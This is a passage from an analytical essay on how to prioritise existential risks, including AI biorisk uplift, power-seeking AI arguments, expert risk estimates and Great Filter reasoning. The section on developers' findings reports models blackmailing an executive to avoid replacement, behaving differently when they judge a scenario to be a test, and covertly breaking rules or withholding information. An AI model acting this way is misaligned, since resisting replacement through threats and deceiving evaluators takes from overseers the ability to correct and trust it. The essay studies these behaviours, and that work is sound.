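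Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it did (6.6%). This difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

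The trial could easily have missed a real effect because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would succeed. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some of the work a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

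AI helps much more when the work is done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts also attempted. The AI alone often did better than the novices using it. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in Hong's trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

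One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get only by doing the work. Another is that the AI gave people wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed trial participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that this happened frequently. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model got both right. Hong's result therefore probably underestimates how much current models help novices.

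We can put the trial's estimates into Sotos's formula to get a sense of scale. If AI multiplied his 3,000 biologists by 1.4, the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to 165, and if it multiplied them by 2.62, to 88. Both losses are large, but much smaller than the loss from his hostile superintelligence. These figures are only illustrations, since completing a laboratory exercise is very different from being able to end civilisation.

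AI might also change P. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise to build a biological weapon. Sotos's one in a million is a guess about people who learned biology for ordinary reasons. Someone who turned to AI to cause harm would be far more dangerous. A thousand such people, each with a one in 10,000 chance per year, would add as much risk as 100,000 of Sotos's biologists.

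Sotos expected this help to come from specialised software, well before anything like a general intelligence existed. The chatbots in these studies are general-purpose systems, and their developers are trying to build more capable ones. So someone who thinks engineered pandemics are the larger threat still has a reason to care how these companies develop and release AI, even if they never worry about an AI with goals of its own.

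## The case that misaligned AI is the risk that matters

If civilisations are rare, the sky would be empty whether or not AI is dangerous. The human survival record can't settle the question either, because it covers only dangers that our ancestors faced. That leaves arguments based on what we know about AI itself, including how people build it and how it behaves in tests. The best-known is about paperclips.

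### The paperclip argument

Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to show how a machine could be disastrous without anyone intending harm. The argument has four steps:

1. People build an AI that is much better than they are at planning, science and persuasion.
2. Its capability does not guarantee that it has goals people would approve of.
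3. Whatever its goals are, it can usually achieve them better with more money, energy and computers, and it can achieve very little if someone switches it off.
4. It therefore takes resources and resists correction, and people can't stop it.

Steps 2 and 3 are the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses Bailey used to argue that AI could be the Great Filter. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for step 3 in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off and would break into other machines to copy itself, unless its designers took special care.

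Step 2 shows only that bad goals are possible. The main reason to think they are likely is that developers train an AI on its behaviour instead of specifying its goals directly. They adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until the behaviour scores well, and several different goals could produce the same score. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants their approval will behave alike as long as people can check the work, but may behave very differently once people can't.

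A takeover of the Earth requires only that AIs pursue something people would try to prevent, and that they are capable enough to succeed anyway. Their goals could be muddled, and there could be many AIs instead of one. Beyond the four steps above, a literal paperclip maximiser would also need a single goal with no upper limit that stays the same while the AI redesigns itself, and the technology to take planets apart.

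AIs wouldn't have to kill anyone or expand to other stars to cause an existential catastrophe. It would be enough if they came to run most companies, power grids and armies, then stopped accepting instructions, and people could never regain control. Someone who finds the paperclip story silly may therefore have no objection to most of the argument. The visibility argument also has less force here, because it applies only to AIs that expand.

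### Putting numbers on the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith estimated the risk of such a takeover by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| By 2070, people can build AIs that have advanced skills, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
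| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

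These figures are judgements, but they help show which steps matter most. If we became certain of the first step, the total would rise only from 5% to 8%. If we then doubled both 40% figures, it would reach 32%. Most of the disagreement about AI risk should therefore be about whether developers can build AIs that don't seek power and whether people could contain those that do. News that AI is improving quickly matters less, unless that speed also affects the later steps, for example by leaving less time to work on them.

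### Would designers set limits?

XiXiDu expected designers to build in limits, and agreed that an AI won't care about humans unless someone makes it care, but thought that it also won't try to take over the universe unless someone makes it do so. Even without limits, XiXiDu argued, an AI would have no reason to pursue its goal as fast as possible unless speed was part of the goal.

This is a good objection to the literal paperclip maximiser but a weaker one to the possibility of a takeover, partly because it assumes that designers specify the goal. If training produces the goal, a designer can ask for a limit without knowing whether the AI has adopted it.

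An AI can also have reason to keep working indefinitely toward a limited goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted. If it cares only about the probability of success, it can always gain a little by building better sensors and counting again. An AI that stopped once it was 95% sure would avoid this problem, and so would one with a small enough budget, provided it couldn't evade that limit.

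So bounded goals would help if developers knew how to give AIs such goals and all wanted to do so. But companies have a commercial reason not to, since they can charge more for an AI that keeps working on a large task than for one that soon stops.

### Grace's objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) divided the case into three claims: superhuman AIs will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad, and a future with such AIs will therefore very likely be bad. Grace listed gaps throughout this argument.

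Grace objects to the first claim on the grounds that "goal-directed" covers a wide range. Businesses want software that can carry out a task, but this doesn't mean they want, or will get, a machine that judges every action by its effect on one overriding aim. A system could be useful even if its preferences were loose and inconsistent, as people's are. AI companies have since built agents that work on their own for hours, so the pressure towards some kind of goal-directedness is real. It is much less clear whether an agent that pursues one goal in the morning and another in the afternoon has any lasting aim of its own.

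Against the second claim, Grace points out that an AI's values might differ from ours only slightly, and that small differences might not be catastrophic. Machine learning is quite good at picking up complicated concepts from examples. Image generators, for instance, learned to draw convincing human faces, including features no programmer specified, although nobody could write down exactly what a face looks like.

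The usual reply is that learning a concept well enough to produce typical examples is much easier than learning it well enough to search for extreme ones. If you ask a system for the image that its face detector rates most highly, you may get something that doesn't look like a face. An AI that pushed the world hard towards whatever it had learned to classify as "good" could go wrong in the same way. But this reply assumes that the AI pushes hard, which returns us to Grace's first objection.

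Grace also doubts that AIs could overpower us. Humans rule the planet largely because they cooperate, accumulate knowledge and own tools, not because each of them is clever. A new AI would face billions of people who already have these advantages, along with other AI systems that don't have goals of their own. AIs could cooperate too, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. If we came to rely on AIs for most work, they wouldn't need to defeat us from outside. But Grace is right that superhuman intelligence alone doesn't determine who would win.

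The cleverest objection to the paperclip argument is that it also implies corporations should already have destroyed us. A large corporation can do things no individual could, and it aims to make money, which is not the same as promoting human welfare. Corporations do cause harm, but they haven't taken over the world.

Unlike AIs, corporations consist of people, who need air and food, may refuse orders and sometimes talk to the police. A corporation staffed entirely by AIs would lack those checks. Still, the comparison shows that being more capable than a person and having different goals isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument depends on how much more capable AIs would be and how different their goals would be, and in 2022 there was little evidence on either.

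### Hanson on starting too early

Hanson accepted that AI would eventually deserve a lot of attention, but doubted that it deserved much yet. In a September 2019 interview, published by the research group AI Impacts as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people would know more about the problem later, and would have more money to spend on it if they saved in the meantime. He asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it made sense to build up a field of research only shortly before it was needed.

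He made an exception for a technology that arrives suddenly. If human-level AI will appear all at once, with the same chance each year and an average wait of two centuries, there is a half per cent chance that it will appear next year. He agreed that this would be high enough to justify starting early.

But Hanson thought progress was rarely like that. The speed of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and even the most cited papers in a field account for a fairly small share of its citations. If AI also progresses in many small steps and human-level AI is a long way off, we should get plenty of warning. He put it at least a century away, perhaps several.

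He also worried that if people heard warnings for decades before there was a serious problem, they might have learned to ignore them by the time there was one. He thought that far too many of the people who think seriously about the future were focused on AI, and that AI would not destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would.

Hanson's advice depended on AI being a long way off, and that now looks like a mistake. Smooth progress can also be fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed outside study of how fast. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as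 it had between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI.)

METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times. Ten years of progress at the old rate would take nearly eight years at 1.3 times the speed, about five at double and just over three at triple.

Part of the evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

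This is some way short of an AI that improves itself. Researchers at Anthropic used the models mainly as assistants, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make very important contributions to training on its own. METR heard of early signs that this might change soon. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

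The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' claims about their productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but this figure comes from informal polls. Making individuals faster also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

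Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it might help other developers go faster.

This answers Hanson's case for waiting by his own standards, though it doesn't show that AI will take over. Hanson thought that useful safety work usually starts from concrete designs, and researchers can now study the actual systems. The year 1000 comparison would fit people who tried to make AI safe before computers existed, but people today have a working model and expect a much better one within a year.

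### What developers have found in their own models

Hanson also expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and developers have seen some. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to email at an imaginary firm. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with a newer system and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but went ahead anyway.

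Nobody had told them to value their own survival, so this looks like a small example of step 3. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid replacement, and it knew of no such case in real use. In another version, Claude first had to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the trials where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. This makes it hard to infer a model's behavior in ordinary use from its behavior in an experiment.

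Training can reduce such behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against acting covertly. The rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

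Anthropic has also published overall judgements of the danger. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the company's finding that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the later Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence clearly.

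METR was less satisfied with the company's reasoning about automated research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI speeding up AI development was very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had overlooked that research might speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. METR's findings in the autumn suggest that this was a serious omission. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

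Incidents have also occurred outside the laboratory. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile cases in 2026 of AI agents carrying out hacking attacks, after which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down. These cases show that a capable agent can do damage, but they are much weaker evidence that one could keep control of anything once people had noticed.

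One can accept the low-risk findings and still think that misaligned AI is the greatest existential risk. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, takes roughly this view. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, he thinks the risk from present models is low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. These estimates are consistent if later models are much more capable and developers don't get much better at controlling them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

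### How the estimates compare

To say that AI is the risk that matters most, we have to compare it with the alternatives. Few people have estimated several existential risks using the same method. The philosopher Toby Ord did so in *The Precipice* (2020). So did the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other.

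The other figures in the table come from surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. These surveys asked only about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and result of the 2023 survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. All the group figures are medians.

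| Who and when | What they estimated | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Natural causes, except disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.004% |
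| AI researchers, 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | not asked | not asked | not asked |

Everyone who compared the hazards put AI first. Ord thought it was three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters thought the total risk was far smaller, but they still rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their estimate for AI is about a twenty-sixth of Ord's, partly because Ord also counted outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent AI dictatorship over billions of living people.

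The ranking also depends on the size of the disaster. Superforecasters in the tournament gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and AI about 2%. Someone who cares mainly about preventing mass death, and not specifically extinction, could therefore cite the same forecasters to put nuclear war first.

Ord put the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers, the kind on which the distraction argument relies, at 1 in 30. That is the same as his figure for engineered pandemics and a third of his figure for AI, so someone can take unknown dangers very seriously and still rank AI above them. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed the main risks and thought climate change had become less of a threat and nuclear war more of one.

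The agreement about AI's rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord and many of the tournament's experts came from a fairly small community that had discussed these arguments for years. The superforecasters came from outside it, and months of debate in the tournament hardly brought the two groups' views closer.

The surveys of AI researchers reach more people but have other problems. The 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others. Portfolio notes that the sample probably contained too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

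The answer depends a lot on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction, the organisers asked the audience almost the same question, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range. People who go to such an event are presumably more worried than most.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. Their answers to two such similar questions differed by 56 years, so their views about extinction probably aren't very precise either. Hanson had complained about the same kind of inconsistency in 2019.

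The researchers in the 2024 survey also disagree with each other. According to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The median is better read as the middle of a wide disagreement than as a measurement of the risk. Asked about their concerns for the next thirty years, 83% were very concerned about AI spreading false information, but only 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

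Newer surveys often include disasters far smaller than human extinction. In a late 2025 study by MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers warn against combining the estimates into one figure because the risks overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

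Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The sample is small, and "a major risk" could mean almost any chance of disaster from 1% up.

### What the forecasting record can tell us

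Since these groups disagree so much about AI, it helps to check which has been right so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

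Some of these forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those in September 2026.

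The superforecasters deserve less trust on questions about AI than their reputation would suggest, but their 0.38% is not necessarily far too low as well. Todd scored forecasts of abilities and revenue, and extinction requires several more things to go wrong. Suppose the superforecasters had underestimated the speed of progress, and had given AI only a one in five chance of becoming powerful enough to be dangerous by 2100. If they became certain that it would, their estimate would rise fivefold, to 1.9%, which is still below the tournament experts' 3% and well below Ord's 10%.

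The forecasters did get some things right. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that its effects on daily life have been puzzlingly small. Those effects may just be late. But the company leaders' good record on the speed of progress gives us little reason to trust their predictions about what a very capable AI would do to the world, whether they expect it to cure diseases or to kill us.

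## How to divide effort among existential risks

Even if AI is the largest existential risk, the next dollar might do more good elsewhere.

### What the next unit of effort buys

Suppose we face several independent risks, and risk number i has a chance pᵢ of destroying us. We survive only if we escape all of them, so our chance of survival is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If a project lowers p₁ by a small amount d, the first term grows by d and the others stay the same. Our chance of survival therefore rises by

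d × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

This formula doesn't include p₁, the size of the first risk. If we face only two risks, one of 10% and one of 3%, cutting the larger by one percentage point raises our chance of survival by 0.97 points, and cutting the smaller by one point raises it by 0.90.

The size of a risk matters because a large risk usually leaves more to remove. Suppose the same money would cut either a 10% risk to 9.9% or a 0.01% risk to 0.0099%, a reduction of one hundredth in each case. The first cut would raise our chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 0.00009 percentage points, about 1,100 times less.

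These are Ord's figures for AI and for natural causes other than disease. Someone who accepts them and still prefers to fund asteroid work must think the money would remove a share of the natural risk about 1,100 times as large as the share of AI risk it could remove if spent on AI. That view isn't absurd, because a new telescope that could halve the natural risk would be worth as much as an AI project that cut AI risk by one part in 2,200.

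People who compare causes often split the value of extra work into importance, tractability and neglectedness. If R people already work on a risk of size p, one more person lowers it by about

d = p × e / R.

Here p is the importance of the risk, and e is its tractability, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when the workforce grows by 1%. Dividing by R accounts for neglectedness, since adding one person increases a small field by a larger proportion.

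If 10,000 people work on the 10% risk, five work on the 0.01% risk, and the two are equally tractable, the next person would do 1.8 times as much good on the smaller risk. That advantage would disappear after about four more people joined, so a tiny, neglected risk can merit a few more researchers but not a thousand.

Existential risks are probably neglected. In a lecture on the Australian Treasury (2026) website, the minister and economist Andrew Leigh argues that markets and governments spend too little on reducing them because most of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries. That is a reason to spend more on all of them, but not a reason to prioritize one over another.

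Some work may make things worse. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. Ord and others think developing it would be a bad idea, because people could use it for mining or war, and those uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. On this view, learning to move asteroids has a negative d, although finding them has a positive one.

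Other projects reduce several risks at once. In an interview with Andy Fitch about *The Precipice*, Ord said that perhaps a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if we could rule out war between great powers. He puts the total at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war alone. Most of the gain would come from reducing other dangers that war makes worse, which a list that ranks hazards one by one would miss.

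### Working on a hazard that stopped everyone

A deadly late filter would be more important than any other hazard but barely tractable, because practically every civilisation before us would have failed to avoid it.

In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman explains this with a story philosophers use to discuss decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there, because Death's prediction had already taken the escape into account. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, since their appointment was in Aleppo.

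If nearly every civilisation fails to reach the stars, nearly every plan that civilisations have adopted must have failed. Our adopting a plan is therefore strong evidence that it won't work, however sensible it looks.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose there have been 10¹⁶ civilisations like ours, a share f of them adopted some plan, and it saved each of those with probability w. The expected number of survivors is

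10¹⁶ × f × w.

We see no civilisations for which the plan worked, so it can hardly have worked for more than a few. If one in a million of the 10¹⁶ civilisations adopted it, its chance of working is at most a few in ten billion. For the plan to have a one in ten chance of working, only a few dozen could have tried it.

Shulman concludes that we could expect a plan to work only if it looked very good on its merits and we were very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting it. A bizarre fluke that made the plan possible only here might justify that confidence. Knowing about the Great Filter would not, because any species with telescopes can notice the absence of visible alien civilizations. He allows that a plan might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail.

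Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, quote advice from Miller and Felton (2017) on finding an unusual plan. Miller and Felton distrust cheap and promising strategies because earlier civilisations will have tried them, and would rather look for knowledge those civilisations couldn't have had. For example, if the universe had to reach a certain age before anyone could detect dark energy, we should put extra effort into finding out whether that discovery can help us.

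Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest leaving some decisions to chance. Humanity could toss coins to decide which technologies to develop, and might by luck skip the one that would kill everybody. If 100 civilisations have died before us, they recommend about seven coin tosses, since seven tosses have 128 possible outcomes. Our chance of survival would then be at best about 1 in 100. If it were much better, other civilisations would have survived by the same method and we would see them.

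With 10¹⁶ dead civilisations, we would need about 53 coin tosses for at best a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance. The method could easily do more harm than good. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a late filter exists, and random choices would lower our chance of survival by one in a billion if it doesn't. The expected loss would then be tens of millions of times the expected gain. Turchin and Yampolskiy say the method makes sense only if we are sure the other explanations of the empty sky are false.

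Miller and Felton suggest that the Fermi paradox should make us slightly more willing to try building a self-improving AI, precisely because it might go wrong and become a paperclip maximiser. Nobody sees any paperclip maximisers, so few civilisations can have tried building such an AI, which makes it one of the few strategies that might not have failed already. Their argument starts from the same observation as the distraction argument but leads to nearly the opposite advice. It requires a late filter, and an AI that got us past the filter by replacing us would not help us.

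### Planning for the worlds where effort matters

Suppose a late filter exists and nothing we do can change our tiny chance, s, of getting through it. Then s multiplies the value of every project that aims to protect humanity's long-term future. If work on AI would be worth twice as much as work on pandemics without the filter, it still is with it. Such a filter is therefore no reason to move money from one to the other.

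In practice we don't know whether there is such a filter. If its probability is L, and a project would be worth G without it, the project's expected value is

(1 − L) × G + L × s × G.

When s is 10⁻¹⁶, the second part is negligible. Every project then keeps 85% of its value if L is 15%, and 1% if L is 99%, so the order of the projects stays the same. Nearly all the value comes from the possibility that the filter is early, in which case the empty sky is no evidence about AI. So when choosing projects, we should mostly use the estimate of AI risk we had before looking at the sky.

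Brian Tomasik reasons similarly in Reducing Suffering's *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*. He weighs each explanation for why we see no sign of aliens by its probability and by how much we could achieve if it were true. We could achieve a lot if the filter is early and little if it is late. Our choices also matter less if other civilisations are common, because they might settle space if we didn't. Tomasik worries that settling space would spread suffering, but his method also works for someone who hopes that humans will do it.

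A late filter would take away nearly all the value of work for the distant future, but curing malaria would keep its value because it helps people long before any filter strikes. Someone convinced that such a filter is unavoidable should therefore move money from reducing existential risks to meeting present needs, not from AI to another existential risk.

The possibility of alien civilisations could also change the order of priorities. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Lukas Finnveden considers what follows if aliens will settle the space we leave empty. If you think that would be good, you have some reason to put improving the quality of the future ahead of preventing extinction from causes other than AI, and the reverse if you think it would be bad. AI is different because an expanding AI would occupy the space itself, whereas a plague that killed us would leave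 it for aliens.

Wei Dai raises a stronger objection in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a 2010 reply to Hanson. Dai thinks we should choose as if we were deciding for every copy of ourselves, in universes with early filters and in universes with late ones. Money spent to prevent late filters is wasted in the early-filter universes. But more civilisations reach our stage in the late-filter universes, so more copies of us live there, and this can justify the spending.

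For example, suppose 10¹⁶ civilisations all take the same precaution, and it raises each one's chance of survival by one in 10¹⁷. On average, it saves a tenth of a civilisation. If ours is the only civilisation, a project that removes one percentage point of risk saves a hundredth of a civilisation on average. Someone who counts the expected number of civilisations saved could therefore give the most weight to a late filter, even though each civilisation is almost certainly doomed. But they need some reason to think that the precaution has any effect.

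Hanson thought that the more of the Great Filter lies ahead, the more carefully humanity should avoid disasters. He favoured refuges because people in them could survive most of the hazards on his list, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Refuges would do little against hostile aliens or a world government that stopped growth. He also wanted people to stop broadcasting to aliens.

Refuges are an obvious idea, so if a late filter exists, plenty of civilisations have presumably built them and died anyway. But the case for refuges doesn't depend on a late filter. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease add up to about 3.4%. If refuges saved humanity's future in a tenth of those catastrophes, they would do as much good as reducing his 10% figure for AI to about 9.7%. Whether that makes them a better investment depends on what each would cost.

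### Risks that build up and risks we face once

Asteroids and nuclear arsenals are state risks, which add up for as long as we remain in a dangerous situation. Building the first superintelligence is a transition risk, which we face once, when we make the change. As Fitch put it to Ord, we should deal with state risks quickly and manage transition risks carefully. These aims conflict if AI could protect us from the other hazards, because taking longer to make it safer delays that protection.

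Waiting adds very little risk from natural hazards. The human survival record suggests a yearly risk of natural extinction below 1 in 14,000, so a ten-year delay would add at most 0.07%. If those ten years lowered AI risk from 10% to 9.9%, the delay would reduce total risk, counting only AI and natural hazards. Delay adds more risk once human-made hazards are included. Ord's estimates put the risk from everything except AI at about 7% per century, or roughly 0.7% over ten years.

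How long should we wait, then? Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a minimal model from 2021 that weighs the two kinds of risk. Let m be the yearly chance that some other hazard destroys us, r the chance that AI would destroy us if we launched it now, and g the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks r. Assume that a successful launch ends all the other risks. Waiting improves our overall chances as long as

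g × r > m × (1 − r),

and the best time to launch is when r has fallen to

m / (m + g).

The table gives the results if AI risk starts at 10% and safety work shrinks it by about a tenth each year.

| Yearly risk from other hazards | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Total chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 14,000 | 49 years | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23 years | 1% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 months | 9% | just under 10% |

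The more dangerous the other hazards are, the sooner we should launch AI and the more AI risk we should accept. This counts against the argument that AI risk is a distraction from larger threats. If a large unidentified danger builds up every year, and a well-designed AI could protect us from it, it becomes more urgent to design AI well.

The total depends only on the ratio of m to g. In the middle row, doubling the speed of safety work would lower the chance of disaster from 3.3% to 2.0%, and so would halving all the other risks. The choice between them therefore depends on which takes less effort. The model is very simple, though, and assumes that someone can decide when to launch and that rivals will wait too.

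Delay can also fail to reduce AI risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the risk of having a powerful AI in use, which grows with every month, from the risk of building a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. Slowing down spreads the same improvements over more months, which increases the risk from use and leaves the risk from building unchanged. Delay therefore helps only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

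Gan illustrates this with judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that gives a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Gan considers a lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats its original development path. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it needs an eighth of that power instead of half to keep to the original pace. It can use much of the rest for safety.

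Gan then asks how productive safety research must be for this plan to keep the monthly risk under a set limit without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Even at that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive than the minimum, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the one-year limit on delays.

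### How AI changes the other risks

The timing model treats the other hazards as fixed until the launch, but AI may change them before then. Bostrom thinks systems slightly short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. They might also lead to medical breakthroughs, but clinical trials would delay the benefits. If death rates change suddenly around then, he expects them to rise.

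*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in under ten years. That technology would presumably include new weapons and new ways to seize power, and institutions would have a tenth of the usual time to respond. If these dangers come from new inventions rather than the passage of time, developing the technology faster doesn't avoid them.

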